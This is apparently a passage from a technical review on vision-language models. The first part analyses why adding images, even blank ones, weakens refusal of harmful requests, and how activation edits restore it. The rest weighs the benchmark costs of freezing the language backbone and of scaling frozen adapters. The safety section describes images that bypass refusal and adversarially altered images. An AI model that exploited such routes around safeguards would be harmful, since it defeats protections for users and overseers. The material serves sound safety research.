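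If the layers that determine whether the model refuses come before image and text have mostly merged, they may not respond to a dangerous picture as they would to a dangerous sentence. The experiments on GLM-5.2 did not locate those layers, so this is a guess for that model.

In *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) looked for a direct link between this distance and safety. They measured the distance by comparing the averages and spread of image and text vectors at every layer. Across several versions of LLaVA-1.5 and related models, a larger distance after projector training was associated with more unsafe answers from the finished model, with a correlation of 0.78.

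That correlation rests on only four separate gap values, because Yang and colleagues list six checkpoints and two pairs of them share a pretrained projector. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA also has a smaller gap than the 7-billion-parameter one, but its Vicuna backbone already refused more text requests. Most of the models' backbones had also been trained before the safety test.

The same list shows that unfreezing the backbone does not reliably narrow the gap. In the smaller LLaVA-1.5, the gap was 3.35 after projector training. It fell to 3.09 after full fine-tuning but rose to 3.81 after LoRA. In the larger model, it was 2.69 after projector training and rose slightly with either method.

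#### The nearest thing to a direct test of refusal

Yang and colleagues then changed the gap on purpose. While training the projector, they added a penalty for the distance between image tokens and the tokens of the matching caption:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{caption}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{distance}}$$

The number $\alpha$ keeps the penalty from overwhelming the captioning task. The training data included no refusals and no other safety examples.

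In MiniGPT-4, the average rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests with images fell from 54.4 to 30.1 percent. The standard recipe keeps Vicuna, the language model, frozen, and the researchers used the official code, although they do not state that Vicuna stayed frozen in their runs. If it did, the two versions had identical language weights and differed only in a small connector. This would be fairly direct evidence that training the connector can change how often a frozen model refuses.

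The size of the effect is less certain. Much of the improvement came on images altered to provoke harmful answers, where the unsafe rate fell from 59.5 to 14.8 percent. These attacks can fail simply because the connector has changed. On the other two types of image, the average unsafe rate fell less, from about 52 to 38 percent. The new connector may also have passed less of the image to Vicuna, which would leave the model closer to its text-only behaviour. Yang and colleagues found only a small loss of visual ability in LLaVA, but they report no visual ability scores for MiniGPT-4.

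### Does an image shift the whole representation?

One explanation for failed refusal is that any image, whatever it shows, moves the model's internal state away from the states in which it learned to refuse. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* tests this on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and on ShareGPT4V, a similar model. All three have fine-tuned Vicuna backbones.

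The researchers used 1,110 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless picture that was not needed to answer it. The smaller LLaVA gave unsafe answers to 1.9 percent of the requests as text alone, 61.5 percent with the picture and 56.9 percent with a blank image. The picture's content made little difference. The model used the same fine-tuned weights with and without an image, so damage from fine-tuning cannot by itself explain the increase.

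When they plotted the state of the last input token, from which the model predicts the first word of its reply, text-only requests and requests with images formed separate groups. They then tried to undo the shift by editing this state at every layer:

$$h_{\text{corrected}} = h_{\text{image}} + \left(h_{\text{text}} - h_{\text{blank}}\right)$$

Here $h_{\text{blank}}$ is the state when the same request comes with a meaningless image. The correction cut the unsafe rate with ordinary pictures from 61.5 to 3.15 percent without any training.

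This supports the idea that the last token's state controls refusal, but it is weaker evidence about why the state changes. If the user's image is the meaningless one, then $h_{\text{image}} = h_{\text{blank}}$ and the formula restores the text-only state, so refusal must return. If ordinary photographs contribute little beyond the general shift, the correction still moves the state most of the way back to the text-only state.

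#### A shift towards "safe"

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, claim that images push the model's state towards the region where it represents safe requests. They studied LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. They made a text-only version of each request by replacing its image with a caption.

Researchers trained simple classifiers to tell safe requests from unsafe ones using the model's internal state. The classifiers were about 90 percent accurate on text but only about 65 percent accurate on requests with images, where guessing would score about 50. When applied to requests with images, the text classifiers labelled about 70 percent of the unsafe ones as safe. The frozen MiniGPT-4 showed the same general pattern as the fine-tuned LLaVA, which suggests that training the backbone does not cause the pattern.

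Zou and colleagues then removed only the part of the shift that pointed towards "safe". On requests that combined an image with text, MiniGPT-4's attack success rate fell from 72.4 to 44.6 percent. Its rate on text alone was 52.7 percent, so the correction did more than undo the effect of the image. Each correction also used a caption of the image, which may have described the danger in words.

#### Images can make a model stricter too

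Adding an image can make newer models either stricter or looser about refusing requests. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) added a blank image to 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sounded risky. They tested 17 models, some with reasoning both on and off, which gave 22 settings. The blank image made the model clearly stricter in 10 settings and clearly looser in 7. They did not group the models by whether the backbone was frozen.

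To separate general caution from the ability to recognise harm, they calculated a refusal threshold:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

$H$ is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, $F$ is the share of harmless ones, and $z$ converts each share into a distance on a normal curve. A lower threshold means more refusals. Adding a blank image raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate from 90.1 to 96.8 percent on harmful requests and from 40.0 to 74.1 percent on harmless ones, so its threshold fell from about −0.52 to −1.25. In terms of the margins discussed earlier, the image moved both kinds of request towards refusal.

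Two versions of LLaVA-1.5 suggest that training determines whether a blank image raises or lowers refusal of harmful requests. The first was trained on data without the flagged harmful examples, and a blank image lowered its refusal rate from 61.8 to 29.3 percent. The second had safety examples with images mixed into its training data, and a blank image raised its refusal rate from 87.2 to 95.4 percent. Both have the same architecture and started from the same chat model, so the architecture alone doesn't determine how image tokens affect refusal.

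In some models, the blank image came after the request. Each token in these models can draw only on the tokens before it, so the image could not have changed how they processed the request, but it still changed how often they refused. In Qwen3-VL-8B, adding the image raised refusals from 46 to 82 out of 100 harmless requests. Preventing later tokens from attending to the image reduced refusals to 55.

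Zhang and colleagues also took the average change that an image causes in the last token's state and added it to that state in text-only requests. Refusals rose from 44% to 65%, while a random change of the same size did not raise them. This is stronger evidence that the shift causes the change in behaviour than the correction used by Liu and colleagues, because it reproduces part of the image's effect without an image.

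### Do image states fail to match the equivalent text?

A second explanation applies when the danger is in the picture. The layers that trigger refusal learned to recognise dangerous words, and a dangerous image may not produce similar enough internal states to activate them. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, using InstructBLIP, which has a frozen backbone, and LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen-VL-Chat, which do not.

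They collected about 20,500 images of subjects such as guns, knives, alcohol and pornography, and had a model write a caption for each. They then asked the three models to describe the harmful content of either the image or its caption. The table shows the percentage of gun examples for which each model avoided a harmful reply.

| Model | Backbone | Original chat model, caption | Vision-language model, caption | Vision-language model, image |
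|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Frozen | 39.45 | 39.27 | 0.75 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | Trained | 52.46 | 51.94 | 1.95 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Trained | 86.42 | 86.90 | 5.72 |

All three models still refused when given captions but almost never refused when given images, so freezing did not prevent this loss in InstructBLIP. If InstructBLIP's language model has the same weights as the original, the two should score identically on captions. Their scores differ slightly, possibly because Xu and colleagues name Vicuna 1.5 as the original model, whereas InstructBLIP uses Vicuna 1.1.

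Describing a photograph of a gun or a bottle of beer is often harmless, and many users with poor sight would want the model to do it, so the task makes the danger look greater than it is. The comparison is still useful because captions describing the same subjects did lead to refusals.

The researchers looked for the layers that trigger refusal by finding where words such as "sorry" gained the most probability. In those layers, the states for images and for their captions were much less similar than their shared meaning would suggest. Adding the caption's average state to every image token restored some refusal, and it helped most in the same layers. But this edit also gives the model the caption's content, including its dangerous words. The result shows that the refusal mechanism still works when it receives suitable input, but not that the mismatch between image and caption states is the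 only reason it fails on images.

### Does the model recognise the hazard and then lose it?

A model can also describe a danger correctly and still fail to take it into account. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of inputs in which one small change makes a situation unsafe. In one pair, the user asks whether they can cross the road, and the images differ only in the colour of the traffic light. The researchers asked each model whether the question and image together were safe and, separately, what colour the light was.

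The three models studied, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, all have language models that their developers trained on images. Together, they judged an unsafe image to be safe in 78 cases. In 61 of those, they correctly answered the question about the visible hazard, so failure to recognise the hazard explains only a minority of the errors.

The researchers traced the judgement through the layers by copying internal states from the safe version of an input into the unsafe version and checking which copies changed the answer. The changed part of the image mattered most in the early layers. The information moved to the words after the image in the middle layers, and later to the last token. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, it reached the last token around layer 44 of 64.

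When a model recognised a hazard but missed its significance, the part of the image showing the hazard affected the model's state as usual. But at the words after the image, the state moved only 9 to 20 percent as far towards "unsafe" as it did in correctly judged cases. When the question was simply about what the image showed, the equivalent figure was 75 to 85 percent. The model could therefore pass information from the image to the words, but did so much less when the question was about safety.

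In these newer models, the final judgement used almost the same internal direction whether the danger came from a word or from an image (cosine similarity 0.92). The decision mechanism could therefore respond to images if the signal reached it, which limits how much the mismatch explanation can account for, at least in these models. But the test measured yes-or-no judgements about safety, and a model may judge a request unsafe without refusing it. The test also used only 60 pairs of images, and none of the models was frozen.

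### What would tell the explanations apart?

In all of these explanations, a working safety mechanism can remain inside the model while an image stops it from producing the right response. Changing internal states can also change the outcome without changing the weights in each account, and later repairs build on this. The explanations differ mainly on where the failure starts.

Part of that disagreement may come from the different kinds of request the studies used. Liu and colleagues put the danger in the text and added an irrelevant picture, whereas Xu and colleagues put it in the picture. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues used combinations in which neither part was dangerous alone. A model could easily fail in all three ways. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the main cause.

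| Test | General shift | Image states do not match text | Hazard signal fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a blank image to a harmful text request | Refusal changes | Little change | Little change |
| Subtract the blank-image shift when the danger is in the picture | Refusal returns | Little change | Little change |
| Make later words attend more to the dangerous part of the picture | Little change | Little change | Refusal returns |

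The blank-image results show a general shift, but they cannot explain why a model catches a danger in one picture and misses it in another. Making later words attend more to the dangerous region corrected 19 of 59 judgements in which the model had recognised the hazard, compared with 10 when the extra attention went to randomly chosen image tokens. This supports the fading-signal explanation for some failures but leaves most unexplained. The second test in the table would be especially informative if the correction used only a blank image, because a caption would reveal the danger in words.

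A frozen model would be the best choice for all three tests. Its text-only states are the same as those of the original chat model, so they show what refusal looked like before anyone added images. The frozen systems in these studies, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, date from 2023 and use versions of Vicuna, whose refusal was fairly weak from the start. A frozen backbone with stronger refusal training would make it easier to see what the image disrupts.

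## How much visual reasoning and text reading does freezing cost?

Freezing the language model barely lowers scores on questions about everyday photographs, but it lowers them more on charts, documents and other images that contain a lot of text. In the fullest comparison, the loss ranges from zero to about 11 points out of 100. The loss can be much larger when only a projector is trained. But in some older experiments, the frozen model did better than the trained one.

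The most useful tests, from 2022 to 2024, compare two versions of one system that differ mainly in whether the language model is frozen.

### The fullest comparison

In 2024, Dai and colleagues tested freezing in NVLM-X, a model with gated cross-attention, at 34 and 72 billion parameters. They compared two versions at each size. Both versions kept the vision encoder frozen throughout. In the first training stage, both also kept the language model frozen while the new layers learned from captions and simple visual tasks. In the second stage, visual instruction tuning, one version trained only the new layers, while the other trained the language model as well.

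The table gives the scores at 72 billion parameters and the points lost by freezing at both sizes. OCRBench scores go up to 1,000 and the others up to 100.

| Test | Subject | Frozen, 72B | Trained, 72B | Loss at 72B | Loss at 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | Everyday photographs | 85.3 | 85.2 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| RealWorldQA | Physical scenes | 65.3 | 66.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| MMMU, validation set | College-level problems with images | 54.4 | 57.4 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
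| MathVista | Mathematics with images | 60.6 | 64.6 | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| TextVQA | Text in photographs | 76.2 | 80.2 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| DocVQA | Scanned documents | 76.4 | 82.9 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| ChartQA | Charts | 76.2 | 82.9 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| AI2D | School science diagrams | 76.2 | 84.2 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| OCRBench | Reading text of many kinds | 722 | 828 | 106 | 106 |

On OCRBench, the frozen 72-billion-parameter model failed 278 of 1,000 items and the trained one failed 172, so freezing led to about 60 percent more errors. Freezing made no real difference on VQAv2, which uses ordinary photographs, so a builder who tested only on such images would conclude that freezing does no harm.

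The frozen model's score of 76.2 appears for three different tests, which may be a copying error. The general pattern does not depend on those three scores, because the losses on DocVQA and OCRBench are also large and the smaller model has similar losses.

A frozen language model also cannot learn from the text-only instructions that Dai and colleagues mixed into the second training stage, so some of the loss on MathVista and MMMU may come from less practice in mathematics and reasoning rather than weaker use of the image. This explanation is less convincing for OCRBench, which mostly tests reading text in images.

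Familiarity with the tests could also favour the trained version, because the training data included practice questions from VQAv2, TextVQA, ChartQA, DocVQA and AI2D, and a model with more trainable weights can adapt more closely to their style. But freezing did not lower the score on VQAv2, and the largest drop was on OCRBench, which is not among those sources.

### Why text and charts may suffer most

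Dai and colleagues suggest that a vision-language model has to adapt quickly to tasks and instructions absent from its language model's text-only training. That is plausible, but it does not explain why VQAv2 scores did not fall similarly. The experiment did not isolate a cause, so the following explanations are conjecture.

One possibility is that reading needs a lot of exact information. A model can say what colour a hydrant is from one property of one object, but to give the total on an invoice, it has to find the right row and column and then copy every digit in order. In an invented example, a trained model gets each character right 98 percent of the time and a frozen one 96 percent. On an eight-character answer, the trained model would be completely correct about 85 percent of the time ($0.98^8$) and the frozen one about 72 percent ($0.96^8$), so a 2-point gap per character becomes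 a 13-point gap per answer.

Another possibility is that general knowledge helps more with photographs than with reading text. A language model can often guess that a banana is yellow or that a man on a beach is holding a surfboard, but it cannot guess an invoice number. Freezing preserves that general knowledge. A blind control, in which both versions answer the same questions without the image, would show how much of the VQAv2 score comes from guessing, but Dai and colleagues do not report one.

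How the image reaches the language model also affects text reading. Dai and colleagues also built NVLM-D, which puts image tokens in the input sequence. When the language model was trained in both designs, NVLM-D scored 92.6 on DocVQA and NVLM-X scored 82.9, while their VQAv2 scores were almost equal. The choice of connector therefore made a larger difference on documents than freezing did. NVLM-X receives image information through only ten added layers, which may be too few for detailed pages, especially if the layers between them are frozen.

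Compressing the image can further weaken text reading. Dai and colleagues tried to train a Flamingo model with a 1.3-billion-parameter language model to memorise 30,000 examples of text in documents. With Flamingo's resampler, which compresses the image, the training loss stayed at around 0.4. Without the resampler, it fell to zero, even though they trained only the cross-attention layers. They suspect that the resampler scrambles the positions of the image patches. The result shows that a frozen language model can write out a document's text if the connector supplies enough detail, although memorising pages is much easier than reading new ones.

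NVLM-X has no resampler, so this kind of compression cannot explain its losses. It may explain part of the weakness of older frozen systems such as BLIP-2, which passes only 32 vectors per image to its language model.

A model with a frozen language backbone can still read documents well. Dai and colleagues list a DocVQA score of 92.2 for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 vision model, whose language weights stayed frozen. That is well above the score of NVLM-X, whose language weights were trained. But Meta used different data and also trained the image encoder, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much freezing hurts reading.

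### Freezing costs more behind a projector

The losses can be far greater when image tokens enter only through the input. In *VILA* (2023), researchers working with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 briefly initialised the projector, pretrained the system on web pages that mix images and text, and then tuned it on visual instructions. They varied whether the language model was frozen in each of the last two stages.

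Each score below is an average over two sets of questions and two captioning tests. Caption scores measure overlap with human captions and can exceed 100, so the averages are not percentages.

| Language model in pretraining | Language model in instruction tuning | Score without examples | Score with four examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Frozen | 13.4 | 37.5 |
| Frozen | Trained | 66.8 | 57.6 |
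| Trained | Trained | 66.8 | 68.8 |

Freezing the language model during pretraining didn't change the score when the prompt contained no examples, but it made the model worse at learning from examples, mostly in captioning. On COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, adding four examples to the prompt lowered the score from 109.4 to 88.0 if the language model had been frozen in pretraining, but raised it slightly, from 112.3 to 113.5, if it had been trained. The instruction data consisted mostly of questions, so captioning was less like the tasks in that data.

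The result for freezing during pretraining does not help a builder who wants to preserve refusal, because instruction tuning still changed the language model's weights. Only the version that scored 13.4 kept the original language model, and it could hardly do the tasks.

The fully frozen version's COCO score rose from 17.4 to 60.2 when the prompt included four examples. The examples gave no information about the new photograph, so the model must already have been receiving some of the photograph's content and needed help with the form of the answer. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP also answer visual questions with frozen language models, which suggests that such a low score without examples depends on the training recipe.

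*PaliGemma* (2024), a report on a 3-billion-parameter model from Google, shows a more moderate loss from freezing. The model connects a vision encoder to the language model Gemma through a single linear layer. The average score was 77.2 when pretraining changed every weight and 70.7 when it changed only that layer. The developers measured both scores after training each version further on every test task, so the later training did not make up for the loss.

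Freezing only the vision encoder did not change the average score, but every option that froze the language model scored significantly worse. The 6.5-point loss therefore seems to come mainly from freezing the language model. It is too large to be chance, since repeated runs usually differed by less than half a point on a task.

Enlarging the projector alone does not appear to solve the problem. With everything else frozen, a two-layer projector scored 69.7, slightly below the 70.7 of a single-layer one. *VILA* used a complete transformer block as the projector to give the frozen system enough capacity, and the result was still poor.

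### Why cross-attention suits a frozen backbone better

Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues (2024), in *What matters when building vision-language models?*, compared the two designs directly while developing Idefics2, an open vision-language model. Both designs used Mistral 7B as the language model and the same amount of training data. The scores are averages over VQAv2, TextVQA, COCO captions and a test of outside knowledge, with four examples in each prompt.

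| Design | Both pretrained parts frozen | LoRA on both parts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image tokens in the input | 60.3 | 69.5 | 9.2 |
| Cross-attention | 66.7 | 67.3 | 0.6 |

Cross-attention beat image tokens by 6.4 points when the parts were frozen but trailed by 2.2 with LoRA. The paper's text puts the gain from LoRA for image tokens at 12.9 points, but the published scores differ by only 9.2. LoRA also adapted the vision encoder, so not all of the gain came from the language model.

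Laurençon and colleagues report no score for full fine-tuning because the loss diverged when they tried to train every weight in the design that uses image tokens. Neither a much lower learning rate nor gradual unfreezing fixed this, but training with LoRA was stable.

The number of new weights explains part of cross-attention's advantage. According to *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024), a later report that discusses this experiment, the cross-attention design had 2.5 billion new weights and the image-token design had 740 million. LoRA added 200 million to each. But the image-token design with LoRA, at about 940 million trainable weights, still beat the frozen cross-attention design with 2.5 billion, so the location of the trainable weights matters as well as their number.

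#### What each design can learn

The difference is easiest to see in a single attention layer. Leaving out a scaling constant, the image changes the vector $x_t$ at text position $t$ by

$$\Delta x_t = W_O \sum_j a_{tj}\,W_V z_j, \qquad a_{tj} \propto \exp\big((W_Q x_t)\cdot(W_K z_j)\big),$$

where $z_j$ is the vector for part $j$ of the image. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which parts of the image a word draws on. $W_V$ determines what information it takes from them, and $W_O$ converts the result into a form that the following layers can use.

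When image tokens enter a frozen language model, all four matrices come from text training. The projector can change only the input vectors $z_j$, and it computes them without the question as input. A projector like LLaVA's also converts each patch separately. The language model's layers, which learned to relate words, must do all the work of finding the right row of a table or matching a label to a bar.

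Cross-attention adds a new, trainable set of these matrices at several depths. The new layers can learn which part of the image matters for the question and how to pass the answer to the next frozen layer. LoRA makes similar learning possible in the design with image tokens by altering the matrices inside the language model. That would explain why LoRA helped this design so much and cross-attention so little.

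Dai and colleagues also attribute the poor results of frozen systems with projectors to the projector's "very limited capacity". Capacity cannot mean only the number of weights, however. The projector in their largest NVLM-D has two layers, with

$$12{,}800 \times 29{,}568 + 29{,}568 \times 8{,}192 \approx 621 \text{ million}$$

weights. That is nearly thirty times as many as in LLaVA-1.5's projector, but it still processes each small region of the image separately and has no access to the question.

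The resampler result in the Idefics2 experiments fits this explanation, because a resampler can combine information from different patches before the frozen layers receive it. Adding one to the frozen design with image tokens raised the score from 51.8 to 60.3. But it also reduced the number of image tokens from 729 to 64, so the frozen model may have scored higher simply because its input was shorter. The Idefics2 average includes little dense text, which is probably why compression helped here but hurt in Dai and colleagues' document experiment.

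#### Where the image information enters

A frozen language model may also make better use of image information that arrives in its middle layers. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) reports the effect of switching off some of the cross-attention layers in the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision. The model kept 103.5 percent of its original performance when only the cross-attention layers between 10 and 65 were active, and 39.5 percent when only the others were.

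An older test with a frozen OPT model of 350 million parameters had a similar result. The model's accuracy on VQAv2 was 18.8 percent when the image vector entered only at the first layer and 30.5 percent when it entered at layers 12 to 23. The early layers of a text model mostly process individual words and their immediate context, so they may be a poor place to introduce an image. This inference is a guess, since neither experiment examined what the early layers do with images.

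Cross-attention may have a disadvantage because the image vectors do not pass through the language model's own layers, so those layers do not update them. *ViCA* (2026) suggests that the effect is small. It stopped the layers of LLaVA-1.5 from updating the image tokens, while the text tokens could still attend to them. The models' accuracy was 100.3 percent of the original at 3 billion parameters, 98.8 percent at 7 billion and 97.4 percent at 13 billion. LLaVA's language model was already fine-tuned on images, so the result might be different for a frozen one.

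### When training the language model made vision worse

In the 2022 Flamingo experiments, training the language model lowered the overall score by 8 points, but the loss varied widely between tests. Alayrac and colleagues measured all of these scores with four examples in the prompt:

| Test | Frozen | Trained from the pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that need outside knowledge (OKVQA) | 42.1 | 33.7 |
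| Questions about photographs (VQAv2) | 55.8 | 47.4 |
| Questions about videos (MSVDQA) | 36.3 | 31.0 |
| Captions for photographs (COCO) | 86.5 | 81.2 |
| Captions for videos (VATEX) | 53.4 | 53.9 |

Training the language model instead of freezing it lowered scores most on question answering and did not lower them on video captioning. This fits the paper's explanation that the model forgot some of its language training, since answering a question usually takes more knowledge and reasoning than writing a caption. Freezing still worked better when the original text data was added to the training. A version with a randomly initialised language model did even worse, scoring 57.8 overall.

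Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried (2023), in *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs*, found a more extreme case. Their system, FROMAGe, connects a language model to images through a few linear layers and can also retrieve pictures to include in its replies. They trained it on about 3 million captioned images and tested freezing on the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model.

The fine-tuned version had a lower loss, the usual measure of learning, than the frozen one on both the training captions and held-out captions, but it did much worse on new tasks. In the first task, the model received a story with five captions and four pictures and had to find the missing last picture. Its first choice was right 12.8 percent of the time with the language model frozen and 6.2 percent with it trained. In the second task, it had to pick the right answer out of 100 candidates in a conversation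 about an image. Accuracy was 14.6 percent with the language model frozen and 1.0 percent, the same as random guessing, with it trained.

The fine-tuned language model had apparently specialised in short captions and lost the ability to follow stories and conversations.

The effect was smaller for the small OPT model. Training its language model raised accuracy on VQAv2 from 33.1 to 35.4 percent, and training the vision encoder too added almost nothing. But this worked only when the learning rate for the pretrained weights was extremely low, a hundredth of the connector's rate. Higher rates caused significant damage.

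### Why the results disagree

Differences between the tests explain much of the conflict. Training the language model improved NVLM-X's scores most on charts and scanned documents, which do not appear in Flamingo's five tests or in FROMAGe's stories and conversations. On VQAv2, training the language model did not improve NVLM-X's score and lowered Flamingo's by 8.4 points. These results are consistent with a frozen model being good enough for general questions about photographs but less suitable for detailed reading.

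*VILA* found that training the language model improved learning from examples in the prompt, whereas Alayrac and colleagues found that it made performance with such examples worse. The kind of training data probably contributes to this disagreement. When *VILA*'s language model was trained during pretraining on separate image-caption pairs, the visual scores were 51.1 without examples and 50.3 with four. With web pages that mixed text and images, the scores were 68.7 and 70.9. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 46.0 to 28.8 percent with the caption pairs and to 40.7 percent with the web pages.

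To check whether longer text was the reason, the researchers split the same web pages into pairs of one image and its matching text. The visual scores dropped to 46.4 and 44.5, so the benefit seems to come from mixing images and text within a document. FROMAGe's poor result after fine-tuning is less surprising given that it learned only from captions, although its training sometimes joined two unrelated examples together.

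Flamingo's result is harder to explain this way, because its data already included whole web pages. Its design may partly explain the result. The smallest Flamingo already had many new weights to train, so training the language model too would help less but could cause just as much forgetting. Idefics2's cross-attention design also gained only 0.6 points from LoRA. Alayrac and colleagues used a small language model and a shortened training schedule for the Flamingo test, and either could have affected the result.

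Adding text data can protect an unfrozen language model, but apparently only if it is the right kind. When *VILA* added one million text-only instructions to the final training stage, visual scores rose from 68.7 to 71.0 without examples and from 70.9 to 72.1 with four examples. The MMLU score recovered fully compared with a Llama 2 model tuned on the same text. *VILA* concludes that the text abilities had been hidden rather than forgotten. Alayrac and colleagues instead mixed in general pretraining text, which gives a model less practice in following instructions.

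The learning rate is another likely factor. Dai and colleagues trained NVLM-X's language model at a maximum rate of 0.00001. FROMAGe's standard rate was 0.0003, thirty times as high. If that rate also applied to the language model, it would probably cause forgetting. The comparison is rough, because suitable rates depend on model size and batch size. A fair test of freezing would tune the learning rate separately for the frozen and trained versions, since a badly chosen rate can make training the language model seem inherently harmful.

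### What newer backbones add

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is less direct. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), a report on a model that turns text, images and sound into vectors for search, states that freezing a text-only backbone seems to limit its understanding of other kinds of input, and that many of the strongest models of this type train the backbone. However, its own experiment tested the effect of training the vision encoder, which greatly improved results.

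*Omni-Embed-Mini* (2026) shows the opposite effect in another family of search models. In the 2.3-billion-parameter version, adding LoRA to the backbone lowered the speech score by 10.53 points and the score for other sounds by 8.40. Image scores changed by less than a point, but the backbone could already process images, and the new training was for speech and sound. The developers think that changing the backbone disturbed the match between the new inputs and the existing vectors. Training the backbone can therefore still harm current models, although search models do not have to write answers or follow complex instructions.

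In *CASA*, Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025) tested cross-attention with a frozen backbone that had already learned to use images. They trained new cross-attention layers for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to replace the image tokens it normally receives in its input. They also fine-tuned the last four layers of the vision encoder. The resulting model kept most of the original's performance and beat earlier cross-attention models of up to 14 billion parameters, particularly on charts and documents.

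This suggests that freezing the weights does not by itself hinder chart reading. A text-only model may do worse because its layers were never trained on visual tasks, and a backbone that has had this training can apparently be frozen afterwards with little loss in performance. The drawback for a builder who wants to keep a chat model's refusal behavior is that this training changes the language weights before they are frozen.

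## Does a larger frozen model close the gap?

A larger frozen language model closes only part of the gap. It improves much more on visual problems that need knowledge and reasoning than on basic perception. The best frozen systems of 2026 remain well behind a leading model trained jointly on images and text.

Most of the evidence on size comes from *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, an October 2026 paper from Base Labs, part of the AI hosting company Baseten. The researchers used the same frozen vision encoder with frozen language models ranging from 4 billion to 743 billion weights.

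### How the adapter study worked

The encoder has about 400 million weights and comes from Kimi K2.6, an open vision-language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The researchers attached it to four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and to two much larger text models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Ultra. Training changed only the projector, which has about 50 million weights.

The layer sizes in the model card, Baseten's *GLM-5.2-Vision (FP8)*, account for that number. The projector first joins each block of two by two patches, so four vectors of 1,152 numbers become one vector of 4,608. Two linear layers then convert it to GLM-5.2's width of 6,144:

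$$4{,}608 \times 4{,}608 + 4{,}608 \times 6{,}144 = 49{,}545{,}216$$

The researchers did not start from random weights. They adapted the projector that Kimi K2.6 already had, which produces vectors for Kimi's own input space. Kimi and the new language model have 95,369 tokens in common but represent them with different vectors. The researchers looked for the linear map that best converts Kimi's vectors $e_t^{\text{Kimi}}$ into the new model's vectors $e_t^{\text{new}}$:

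$$\min_{W,\,c} \sum_t \left\| W e_t^{\text{Kimi}} + c - e_t^{\text{new}} \right\|^2$$

The old projector ends in a linear layer, so $W$ and $c$ fold into that layer without adding any weights. The map fit poorly and provided only a rough starting point. For the Qwen3 models, its squared error was 77 to 89 percent of the error from always outputting zero.

In the first training stage, the projector learned from 131,072 conversations about images from 13 public sources. Another model, Kimi K3, wrote the questions and answers. The second stage was the reinforcement learning described earlier, on competition mathematics problems shown as pictures. Half the reward was for a correct answer and half for reasoning in the required format. The Qwen3 models received 150 updates of 64 problems each.

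### What improves with size

The researchers tested the models on MMMU's college-level problems and on MMMU-Pro, a harder version with more answer options. They also used BLINK, which tests basic perception, such as judging which of two points is closer to the camera. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Language model | MMMU-Pro before reinforcement learning | MMMU-Pro | MMMU | BLINK, single-image tasks |
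|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 26.5 | 31.9 | 49.1 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.6 | 41.3 | 63.0 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 44.5 | 45.3 | 62.6 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 44.4 | 43.4 | 64.2 | 52.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra 550B | – | 56.9 | 67.3 | 56.6 |
| GLM-5.2 743B | – | 56.8 | 71.4 | 50.9 |
| Random guessing | – | 12.2 | 26.4 | 41.9 |

The MMMU-Pro score rose by 13.4 points between 4 and 14 billion parameters, while the BLINK score rose by 5.4. GLM-5.2 did no better on BLINK than Qwen3 32B, although it has 23 times as many parameters. On one BLINK task, judging which of two surfaces is darker, GLM-5.2 scored 28.4 percent and Qwen3 32B scored 41.0 percent.

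Much of this difference probably arises because reasoning helps with some tasks more than others. Before reinforcement learning, a 14-billion-parameter system scored 33.2 percent on MMMU-Pro with reasoning mode off and 44.5 percent with it on. On BLINK, it scored 49.7 percent with reasoning off and 49.4 percent with it on. A model can solve an accounting problem by reasoning once it has the figures, but reasoning does not help much if the projector failed to convey which point is closer.

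It is too early to conclude that size stops helping at 14 billion parameters. The 1.9-point difference between the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models is small enough to be chance, and the larger model may have needed more training. In every Qwen3 run, the loss plateaued for hundreds of steps and then fell sharply. The fall came around step 700 for the 14-billion-parameter model and around step 1,100 for the 32-billion one. Both trained for 2,048 steps, so the larger model had about 400 fewer steps after the fall, and it finished with a slightly higher loss.

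During the plateau, removing the images from 16 examples raised the loss from about 0.9 to 4.01, so the model was already using the images. A builder who stopped training then would have had a working connector but missed most of the improvement.

### How much of the score comes from the image?

The researchers ran a blind control to find out how many questions the models could answer from the wording and the answer options alone.

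| Test | GLM-5.2, blind | GLM-5.2, with image | Gain for GLM-5.2 | Gain for Nemotron-3-Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 63.6 | 71.4 | 7.8 | 6.4 |
| MMMU-Pro | 42.3 | 56.8 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| BLINK, single-image tasks | 41.7 | 50.9 | 9.2 | 15.4 |
| BLINK, multi-image tasks | 37.8 | 39.6 | 1.8 | 8.8 |

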